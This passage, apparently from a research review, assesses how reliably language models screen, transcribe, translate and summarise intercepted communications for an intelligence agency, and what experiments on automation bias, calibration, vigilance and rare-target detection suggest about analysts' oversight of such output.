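Other results are in the same range or lower. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b screened papers on seven infectious diseases with an average recall of 72%, ranging from 64% for Marburg to 77% for Zika. *SESR-Eval* (2025) proposes that a model is useful as a first screener if its recall exceeds 95% with a precision of about 50%, because a missed paper is harder to recover than a wrongly included one. None of these runs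 meets that standard. According to *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), an earlier study reached 100% recall in some cases by biasing the prompt towards inclusion, but this leaves reviewers with more to read.

With intercepts, reviewers would have to read much more irrelevant material for each relevant item. Even the most selective run in the gaze study kept 28% of the papers that full reading showed to be irrelevant. The invented agency's filter kept only 1% of irrelevant intercepts, and that was already more than its analysts could read. The comparison is a little unfair, because a reviewer had already removed the obviously irrelevant papers and most intercepts are presumably easy to reject. Even so, the base rates are so different that the precision figures don't carry over to intercepts.

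The recall figures are probably too high as well. In their preregistered study, Figalová and colleagues could count a paper as relevant only if at least one of the four original screenings had kept it. All four screenings rejected the same 209 papers, which nobody then read in full. A later run selected 13 of those papers, and two of them looked as though they should have been read.

### Summaries that drop the qualifications

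In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about some people into claims about people in general, past results into present facts, or descriptions into recommendations. Similar changes in the summary of an intercept would turn "two of them said they might leave" into "they are leaving".

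In their summaries, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the original claims in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude models did so least, and their summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the originals. The models' summaries of medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim as human experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Reducing the randomness of the output to its minimum cut the odds by 76%.

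The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so there is no reason to assume that the problem has since gone away by itself. The error is also hard to catch, because every word of the summary can be traced to something in the text.

Phone calls are also difficult because they are long. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) at BBN, part of the US defence contractor RTX, had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries of real calls lasting about ten minutes. The calls were in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, mostly between friends and relatives. The researchers counted how many of the most important facts in each call appeared in the summary. Working from accurate human translations, GPT-4o included 28% of those facts for the Arabic calls and 50% for the Russian ones. DeepSeek-R1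 included more but made more things up.

### From one wrong word to a confident summary

A woman tells her sister on the phone, in Arabic, "The operation is after the summer," meaning their mother's knee surgery. The Arabic word for summer sounds much like the man's name Saif, and on a bad line the speech recogniser writes "The operation is after Saif." The word for operation can refer to surgery or to an attack. Because the transcript mentions neither summer nor the knee, the translation reads "The attack is after Saif." The summary then reads "Caller confirms that the attack will follow Saif's arrival."

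The example is invented, but each step resembles something researchers have recorded. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the model that received the text chose the wrong action. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, a recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the model answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

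Sung and colleagues tested the whole chain of transcription, translation and summarization on their phone calls. The Arabic transcripts had a word error rate of about 50%. The summaries' coverage of the important facts fell from 28% with human translation to 22% with machine translation, and to 17% when a machine did the transcription too. But according to the researchers' checking software, the share of the summaries' statements supported by the real conversation fell only from 98% to 95%. When the input got worse, GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries, which would make the call look dull to an analyst.

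Even the 95% is probably too high. The researchers' checking software rejected only 40% of the statements that human annotators had marked as unsupported, at the setting used, although some of the annotators' marks were wrong. One of the Spanish calls also shows what can go wrong inside a vague summary. In the summary of the human translation, a man called Carlos "received no assistance" during a visit. In the summary of the machine translation, he was not receiving much attention. When the call was also transcribed by machine, the summary mentioned the "lack of interest shown by Carlos".

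*OSynth* (2026) used a language model to correct meeting transcripts in which about 56% of the words were wrong. The model shortened speakers' turns by a quarter on average and gave the reader no sign that text was missing.

Using a better language model to read a transcript doesn't make up for transcription errors. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found that these errors reduced the performance of strong and weak models by about the same proportion, because the information was already missing from the transcript. One wrong Korean character could change the meaning of a question.

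If transcription, translation and summary each preserve the meaning of 90% of calls, and their errors are unrelated, all three succeed on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of calls. In practice the errors are related, because a noisy call in a rare dialect is likely to fail at every stage. The share of spoiled calls may therefore be lower than 27%, but most of them will come from the same groups of speakers.

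One remedy is to go straight from audio to a translated summary. In *VoxSumm* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on spoken news this way than when it worked from another system's transcript and then translated its own summary. Jung and Choi also found an advantage for direct audio input in noise. Direct systems also make mistakes (one replaced "rap" with "rock"), and they may not produce a transcript, in which case an analyst who doubts the summary has to go back to the recording.

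### What people could not read without them

These results should be judged against how well people do the same work and how much of it they can do. The experienced reviewer in the gaze study found the same share of relevant papers as GPT-5.4, but read 58 abstracts an hour and needed nearly 20 hours for the whole set. GPT-5.4 took a little over an hour, with perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* cites a review in which two people needed 189 days to screen 14,923 abstracts. The invented agency receives two-thirds as many items from its filter every day.

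The reviewer's hours didn't include breaks, so the model was compared with a person who could rest. A model's hundredth batch need not be worse because of the first 99, and the model would presumably do better than a reader at the end of a night shift.

Models also do well as second readers. In the gaze study, the reviewer and the team of assistants together found 98.1% of the relevant papers. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 together found 97.2%, with almost the same number of papers to read in full. An agency that can't assign two people to each item could therefore get most of the benefit of a second person from a model, as long as the first person reads everything. An overloaded agency can't have someone read everything, but it could pair a person with a model on a sample or on its most important cases.

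For many languages, the only alternative to a machine transcript is no transcript. *Bulbul* (2026), which presents a collection of Arabic dialect speech, cites an open recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, and an agency is unlikely to have linguists for all of them. Even a transcript with half its words wrong may contain a name or a place that helps a linguist choose which of 10,000 calls to play. A bad transcript does much less harm when it is used to choose recordings for a person to listen to than when it is the only record of what somebody said.

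### Calibration and repeated runs

An agency with too few linguists would like to send them only the items that the model is unsure about. For this the model's confidence has to mean something. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

share correct among items given confidence p = p

Suppose an agency decides not to check translations that a model marks 95% certain. A calibrated model gets about 50 of every 1,000 such translations wrong, but if only 80% are correct, 200 errors go unchecked. The agency can fairly easily correct for a constant exaggeration by testing the model on calls with known translations and then treating "95%" as "80%". The problem is much worse if the model gives wrong translations the same confidence as right ones, because then no cut-off separates them.

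*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the words models use to express confidence don't reliably match how often they are right, and that the ranking of those words changes from one set of questions to another. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 ways of estimating a model's confidence, and all of them did much worse when the questions involved kinds of uncertainty besides gaps in the model's knowledge. On the study's main scale, where higher is better, one method based on the model's own statements fell from 0.76 to 0.08 in the worst case. This matters for intercepts, where a single sentence can be uncertain because the line is bad, a word is ambiguous and the speaker is vague.

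Intelligence reports use words such as "likely" to tell ministers how probable an event is, and US standards tie these words to ranges of probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of numerical predictions and asked them to pick the right phrase from a list. The models mostly picked the same phrase when asked again, but their choices were inconsistent across cases. For example, they used a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They were also worse at conveying how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was. Giving them the key figures directly didn't fix this. The study tested only the choice of phrase, which is narrower than testing whether a model can recognise its own errors.

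Running a model twice is another way to find doubtful items. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time with the same instructions. The two runs had nearly identical recall and agreed on 91.7% of the abstracts. They disagreed on the other 94, of which 29 were relevant. Having a person review those 94 would be worthwhile, since nearly a third were relevant, but it would not recover the 40 relevant papers that both runs rejected. If the two runs' errors had been unrelated, they would have rejected only about nine of the same relevant papers. The correlation between their errors, by the earlier measure of overlap, is about 0.68, so a second run of the same model is a weak check on the first.

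A model's confidence in its summary may also leave out uncertainty from earlier stages. The model that summarises the sisters' call receives a clean English sentence about an attack and a man called Saif, and its confidence that the summary matches that sentence may be justified. The uncertainty arises in speech recognition, two stages earlier. Unless the system passes that uncertainty along with the text, the call won't go to the person who could have played the recording.

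An agency can measure calibration for transcription and translation because a linguist can check the output against the audio. It can do the same for relevance if people read enough of the discarded material. Predictions about intent often can't be checked this way. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the cousin of the man in Lyon plans to take part in an attack. To check that figure, the agency would need many similar cases in which it later found out what the person had intended. If police stop the cousin at the airport, nobody learns what he intended, and if he stays at home, he may have changed his mind or never had a plan.

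## Experiments on how people use machine advice

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if the analyst reading its output knows when to overrule it. Automation bias leads analysts to accept summaries they should have doubted, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice that is right, for example by skipping a dull-looking call that the software correctly ranked near the top.

Researchers measure both failings by giving people a task, some advice and a chance to change their answer. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, and some from military cadets and members of the public. Intelligence analysts have given interviews about their trust in AI, but no agency has published an experiment on how often analysts catch AI's mistakes.

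### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers randomized which adviser participants got and whether the advice was right.

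Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a quiz and questions about exposure and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

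These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Many participants had good reason to want help, since on average they identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. About half of the advice was wrong, so it was no better than guessing either, but participants couldn't find this out because they got no feedback after the practice rounds.

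### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time the study counted errors, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

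The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. It gave error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about twice as high as the first pair. The rates differ mainly because the lower ones are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, while the regression counts only the rounds with wrong advice. In about half of the easy rounds the advice was right, so nobody could make this error. The cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice, or 7.8%, and the civilians made 143 in about 796, or 18.0%. The higher rates are the relevant ones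 for an agency that wants to know what happens when its model is wrong.

The same arithmetic makes the figures for rejecting right advice doubtful. If the cadets received right advice in about 258 rounds, the 229 rejections that Kahn and colleagues report are nearly nine in ten of them. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those rounds they were probably already right and had no reason to change their answer. The count seems to include people who agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that the count can't distinguish distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer. Their finding that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms therefore deserves little weight.

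The finding that the cadets resisted wrong advice better is more solid, but the reason is unclear. They knew more about AI than the civilians and were much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52%. Yet neither difference predicted errors in the regression, while being at West Point did. Kahn and colleagues think military training helps but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes.

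The cadets changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%), while the civilians made almost no distinction. The "well-tested" adviser was actually wrong as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the description were accurate. An agency that tells its analysts that a model has passed its tests should expect them to rely on it more, including for dialects that the tests didn't cover.

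The 8.3% is hard to apply to intercepts for several reasons. The participants were cadets, not analysts, and they spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, whereas an analyst works a whole shift. The experiment also measured only commission errors (acting on wrong advice). It could not measure omission errors, such as never opening an unflagged call, because participants had no chance to act on anything the adviser had failed to mention.

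The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. An analyst who opens a summary usually sees the machine's version first. The advisers' poor record may also have helped. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Analysts have good reason to stop checking a model that has been right 95 times in a row.

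### Doctors who received wrong advice

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is closer to the situation of an analyst reading a summary. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

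The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points overall and 18.3 points for the diagnosis they considered most likely. These figures average all six cases, although only three contained planted errors, so they understate the harm, as the 3.9% for the cadets does. If the errors did harm only in those three cases, the 18.3-point gap would be about 37 points there. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

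*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found even larger effects among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

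*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial at the other end of the range, in which pathologists examined lung tissue. The software was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted the error and did worse as a result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, also found a low rate of automation bias, about 7%.

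| Who received wrong advice | Task | Errors caused per 100 pieces of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | Identifying aircraft | 8 |
| Pathologists | Examining lung tissue | 10 |
| Young civilians | Identifying aircraft | 18 |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rating mammograms | 37 |
| Physicians in Pakistan | Choosing the likeliest diagnosis | about 37 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rating mammograms | 60 |

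The rows are only roughly comparable, because the studies defined errors differently and the figure for Pakistan depends on the assumption above. Still, a reviewer is a good safeguard if they accept 8 of every 100 mistakes a model makes, and a poor one if they accept 60.

People may also defer to advice in general, not just to advice from machines. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried. The cadets, too, changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI. Replacing the model with a junior analyst to write summaries would therefore not remove the problem. But a model can repeat the same misunderstanding across every call the agency collects,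 while a junior analyst's misunderstanding affects only the calls they handle.

### When people reject good advice

Doctors also fail to use advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and left the others with conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with access to GPT-4 may have rejected good answers, and others may have asked poor questions.

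In intelligence work, rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification.

Accepting bad summaries and rejecting good ones call for opposite corrections. An agency that finds its analysts accepting too many bad summaries can tell them to be more sceptical, but they will then reject more good ones too, so it needs analysts who can tell good summaries from bad.

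### How hard the advice is to check

Checking a machine's advice takes more effort in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated each task by how hard it was to verify the machine's output. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, although many researchers had believed it occurred only when people did several things at once. They conclude that the bias seems to depend on how much mental effort a decision requires. Few of the studies had tested statistically whether people did worse with automation than without it, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

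It fits part of the table. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could check the advice by comparing three visible features with a guide, whereas a radiologist has no such guide to a mammogram. The lung pathologists fit less well. They adopted few of their software's errors, even though it was nearly always right and their slides were presumably hard to read.

An experiment on prescribing software doesn't fit either. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on wrong alerts and missed errors that the software had failed to flag, but neither a more complex task nor interruptions made this worse. The experiment measured omission errors, which the aircraft tests could not. Correct alerts also greatly reduced prescribing mistakes, so turning the software off would have removed this benefit.

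Checking can be harder for intercepts than in any of these tasks. An analyst who speaks no Arabic may doubt the summary of the Lyon call, but still needs a linguist to tell whether the speaker said "don't".

### What officers and analysts say about trust

Surveys and interviews have reached people closer to the work. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of an invented war in which the army used a new AI tool. The descriptions differed in nine features, such as the tool's purpose and precision. The officers rated their trust in the tool on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

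Average trust was 0.68 when the tool collected intelligence, higher than when it carried out strikes. It was 0.70 for the most precise tools and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers also preferred tools that left people some control and that came under international regulation. These preferences are sensible, but in practice nobody tells officers how precise a tool is. The greater trust in AI for collecting intelligence may also be misplaced, because an error at that stage can lead to a strike later.

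Lushenko (2023) warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may also approve tools they distrust. If so, distrust among senior officers does not guarantee caution.

CETaS, the security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, held interviews and focus groups with people from intelligence agencies and assessment bodies, and ran a simulated exercise with senior officials. Decision-makers were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to explain their causes. They were also more willing to trust its findings when non-AI sources supported them. But summaries of two intercepted calls may seem to support each other because the model that transcribed and summarised both made the same mistake twice.

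An earlier report from the same centre stressed that much depends on the analyst's expertise and that developers need to understand how analysts really work, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*.

None of this shows how people behave when a model is wrong, and the cadet experiment suggests that stated attitudes predict this poorly. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to believe it is more accurate than people. Yet in the regression, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

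People are also poor judges of how much the advice has helped them. In an experiment by Ong and colleagues, clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, they felt more confident and found the work easier with the chatbot, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. An agency that asks analysts whether a new tool helps should therefore expect them to say yes even if it doesn't.

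### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who record their own judgement first can't just copy the machine's. The aircraft experiments don't show how much this helps, because every participant answered first, so there was no comparison group. In Shi and colleagues' study of AI safety questions, groups that saw a model's answers first did worse on the questions the model got wrong, though the difference may have had other causes.

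In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, reported in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. That is encouraging for agencies that can't have analysts decide first on everything, but average performance can improve even if people do worse in the cases where the AI is wrong.

People can also easily abandon a first judgement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right unaided and the model was wrong, they kept their right answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one.

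Whether or not recording analysts' first judgements improves accuracy, it lets the agency see how often they change their minds after reading the machine's version. Where the agency later learns the truth, it can also see whether they were right to change them. Without that record, it cannot tell an analyst who agrees with a summary from one who has never questioned it.

### Explanations and citations

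A common proposal is to have the software show its reasons. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made users think for longer when they disagreed with the model. Longer thinking does not necessarily reduce errors, and the paper also cites evidence that explanations can make users too confident and serious errors harder to notice.

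Citations changed what the 46 physicians did, for better and for worse. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, 77% accepted the correction if a citation supported it, compared with 34% without a supporting citation. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so those already inclined to believe the model may have read its sources more generously, and the citations may explain only part of the difference.

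Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Let h be the share of cases that people get right unaided and a the share that the model gets right. Let t be the share of good corrections that people accept and s the share of their own right answers that they give up for wrong advice. If the two sets of errors are unrelated:

change in accuracy = (1 − h) × a × t − h × (1 − a) × s

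Suppose analysts are right 70% of the time on their own and respond to citations as the physicians did. If the model is right 90% of the time, adding citations raises the analysts' accuracy from 79% to 86%. If the model is right half the time, adding citations lowers their accuracy from 72% to 59%, which is worse than having no model. Citations help only if the model is right more than about 76% of the time.

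An agency may not know which side of that line it is on, since the same model can do well on Syrian calls and badly on Emirati ones. The citation may also come from the same faulty process as the claim. If the transcript of the Lyon call omits the word "don't", a summary saying that the cousin should travel on Thursday can support this with an accurate quotation from the transcript. A link to the right ten seconds of the recording would be a better citation, if the reader understands Arabic.

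### Warnings, responsibility and training

*Check the box!* tested warnings in personnel selection. Some participants were told that the system could make errors, others were told that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group got neither message. In the first task, the warned group spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, against 48 seconds in the control group and 55 in the group told they were responsible. But the warned group spent 121 seconds on the less detailed pages at the same level, against 234 in the control group. Each group had only about 30 people, and their times varied widely. If the warning had an effect, it was on where people looked, and looking at more detail doesn't guarantee a better decision.

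The evidence on training is mixed. The physicians in Pakistan still lost accuracy to bad advice after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have lost more without the course. The cadets, who had years of military education, did much better than the civilians, but their task was easier, and something other than their education may explain the difference. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded in 2017 that the remedies tried until then, including encouraging people to verify the software's output, had achieved little.

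An older review, whose abstract Ethical Psychology (2026) reproduces, lists ways to reduce automation bias, including training and emphasizing accountability. It also lists software changes, such as moving the advice elsewhere on the screen, updating the confidence level shown with it, and giving users information instead of a recommendation.

For the Lyon call, the software could give information by marking the seconds of audio where its transcription confidence is lowest, leaving the analyst or a linguist to work out what the man wants his listener to do. The marks would direct attention to the missing "don't" if confidence was low at that point. Otherwise, the analyst would see an unmarked recording and a transcript that reads well.

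## Experiments on rare targets, long shifts and time pressure

Analysts also miss things even when no machine has advised them. Their attention fades over a long shift, they overlook things they rarely see, and they make more mistakes when they hurry. Most experiments on these problems use pictures, such as X-rays of luggage, but hospitals and computer security teams have long experience with people reviewing streams of mostly false alerts.

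### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and they had to report each skip. Shalev reports in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that they missed many more skips after the first half hour and kept missing them for the rest of the session. A half-hour break restored their performance completely.

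A telephone message urging participants to try harder also helped. It probably helped by interrupting them, since *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced the decline in vigilance.

Later researchers have found the decline again and again but still argue about its cause. Signal detection theory separates a watcher's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else, from their criterion, which is how sure they need to be before they say yes. Sensitivity, written d′, depends on the share of targets they find and the share of harmless items they wrongly report:

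d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of harmless items reported)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1.

Klein and Feltmate trace 75 years of research on whether watchers become stricter about saying yes over time or less sensitive, meaning worse at telling targets from everything else. Reviews in the 1970s concluded that they mostly become stricter. A 1995 review of 42 studies found that sensitivity usually fell as well. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these tasks raise so few false alarms to begin with that the number can't fall much further, which makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words, and included some creatures without four legs to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the two kinds of creature,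 people had become stricter but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate think lost sensitivity shouldn't be ruled out everywhere, and they add that some watchers may stop looking for a while.

The cause matters to an agency because the remedies differ. An analyst who has become stricter about what to report still notices the odd phrase but lets it pass, so an instruction to report doubtful cases might help. But one whose mind has wandered needs a break instead.

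Professionals at real work hold up better than Mackworth's volunteers. European rules make airport screeners stop looking at X-ray images after 20 minutes, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, then followed 22 screeners at an international airport for four months. The airport's software projected images of weapons into some of the real bags, which showed how many the screeners caught. Their hit rate stayed steady when the flow of bags was light or average. When it was heavy, they sped up and missed more as the session went on. (The paper prints the statistic for this combined effect with a plus sign, which would mean the reverse, but its text and an earlier study that it cites suggest a misprint.)

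In that earlier study, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of the projected weapons at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The 22 screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so neither study provides much evidence about performance in the seventh hour of a shift.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays for a target and varied only how often one was there. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did. Some misses in experiments of this kind happen because people get used to pressing "no" and press it by mistake. They often catch the mistake if they can take back their last answer.

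Slips are a less likely explanation for radiologists, who write a report on each case. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of what they read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in its daily work.

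The setting changed along with the rarity of the targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. But Evans and colleagues point out that, if anything, the radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real.

The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people both want more evidence before they call something a target and give up the search sooner. In the Lyon call, the man mentions his cousin near the end. An analyst who wants more evidence hears the remark but dismisses it, and one who stops listening after three minutes never hears it.

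*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

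A stricter criterion doesn't explain all the missed cancers, though. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy mammograms in the laboratory and 20% in their daily work. If they had only become stricter, that drop should have raised their misses from 12% to about 17% by the formula for d′, but they missed 30%. Giving up the search early may explain some of the remaining misses, and so may chance, since there were only 50 cancers. Early quitting can't fully explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare, either. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found the effect in people monitoring a moving display, where there is no separate search to give up.

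Some targets appear far less than 1% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a phone game about airport screening, in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer. Similarly, even if one intercepted call in 100 matters, a call that matters because someone cancels a journey may come up once a year.

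Being strict about rare things is sensible in ordinary life, as Evans and colleagues say, but it suits intelligence work badly if a miss costs far more than a false report. With p as the chance that a call matters, an analyst who wants to keep the total cost down should report the call when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false report

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should report any item with more than a one in 1,001 chance of being a target. But the average item reaching the invented agency's analysts has a one in 106 chance, well above that threshold. Analysts who followed the rule would report nearly everything and leave the sorting to the officials who read their reports.

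### Less time for each item

*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* estimates that radiologists who read twice as fast run about a 25% higher risk of missing something. The invented agency's analysts would have to work about twice as fast to look at everything their first filter passes. If they normally miss 30% of the important items they read, a 25% increase would take that to 37.5%, so they would recognise 62.5%. Skimming everything does as well as using a stricter filter when analysts recognise 63%, so on this estimate the agency would have little reason to prefer either. However, a radiologist reading fast still sees the whole image, unlike an analyst who skims a long call.

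Pace may matter more than the time of day. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* measured how often an emergency department had to correct its radiologists' reports. The correction rate was slightly lower at night than by day, though the difference could be chance. Other research has found more errors at night. In this department, the night staff read 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day, and the hospital gave them 24 hours' rest before a night shift.

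Extra time doesn't reliably stop people from missing rare targets, though Caruso and colleagues cite one experiment in which a forced delay made people less strict. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners also found more banned objects during a burst of them and stayed sharper afterwards. The same idea lies behind seeding the stream with test items whose right answer is known.

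### From pictures to conversations

The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays in view, according to Klein and Feltmate. Mackworth's volunteers had to notice a brief skip of a pointer, whereas a transcript stays on the screen, so detection should decline less among analysts who read. Analysts who listen are closer to the volunteers' position, although they can replay a recording.

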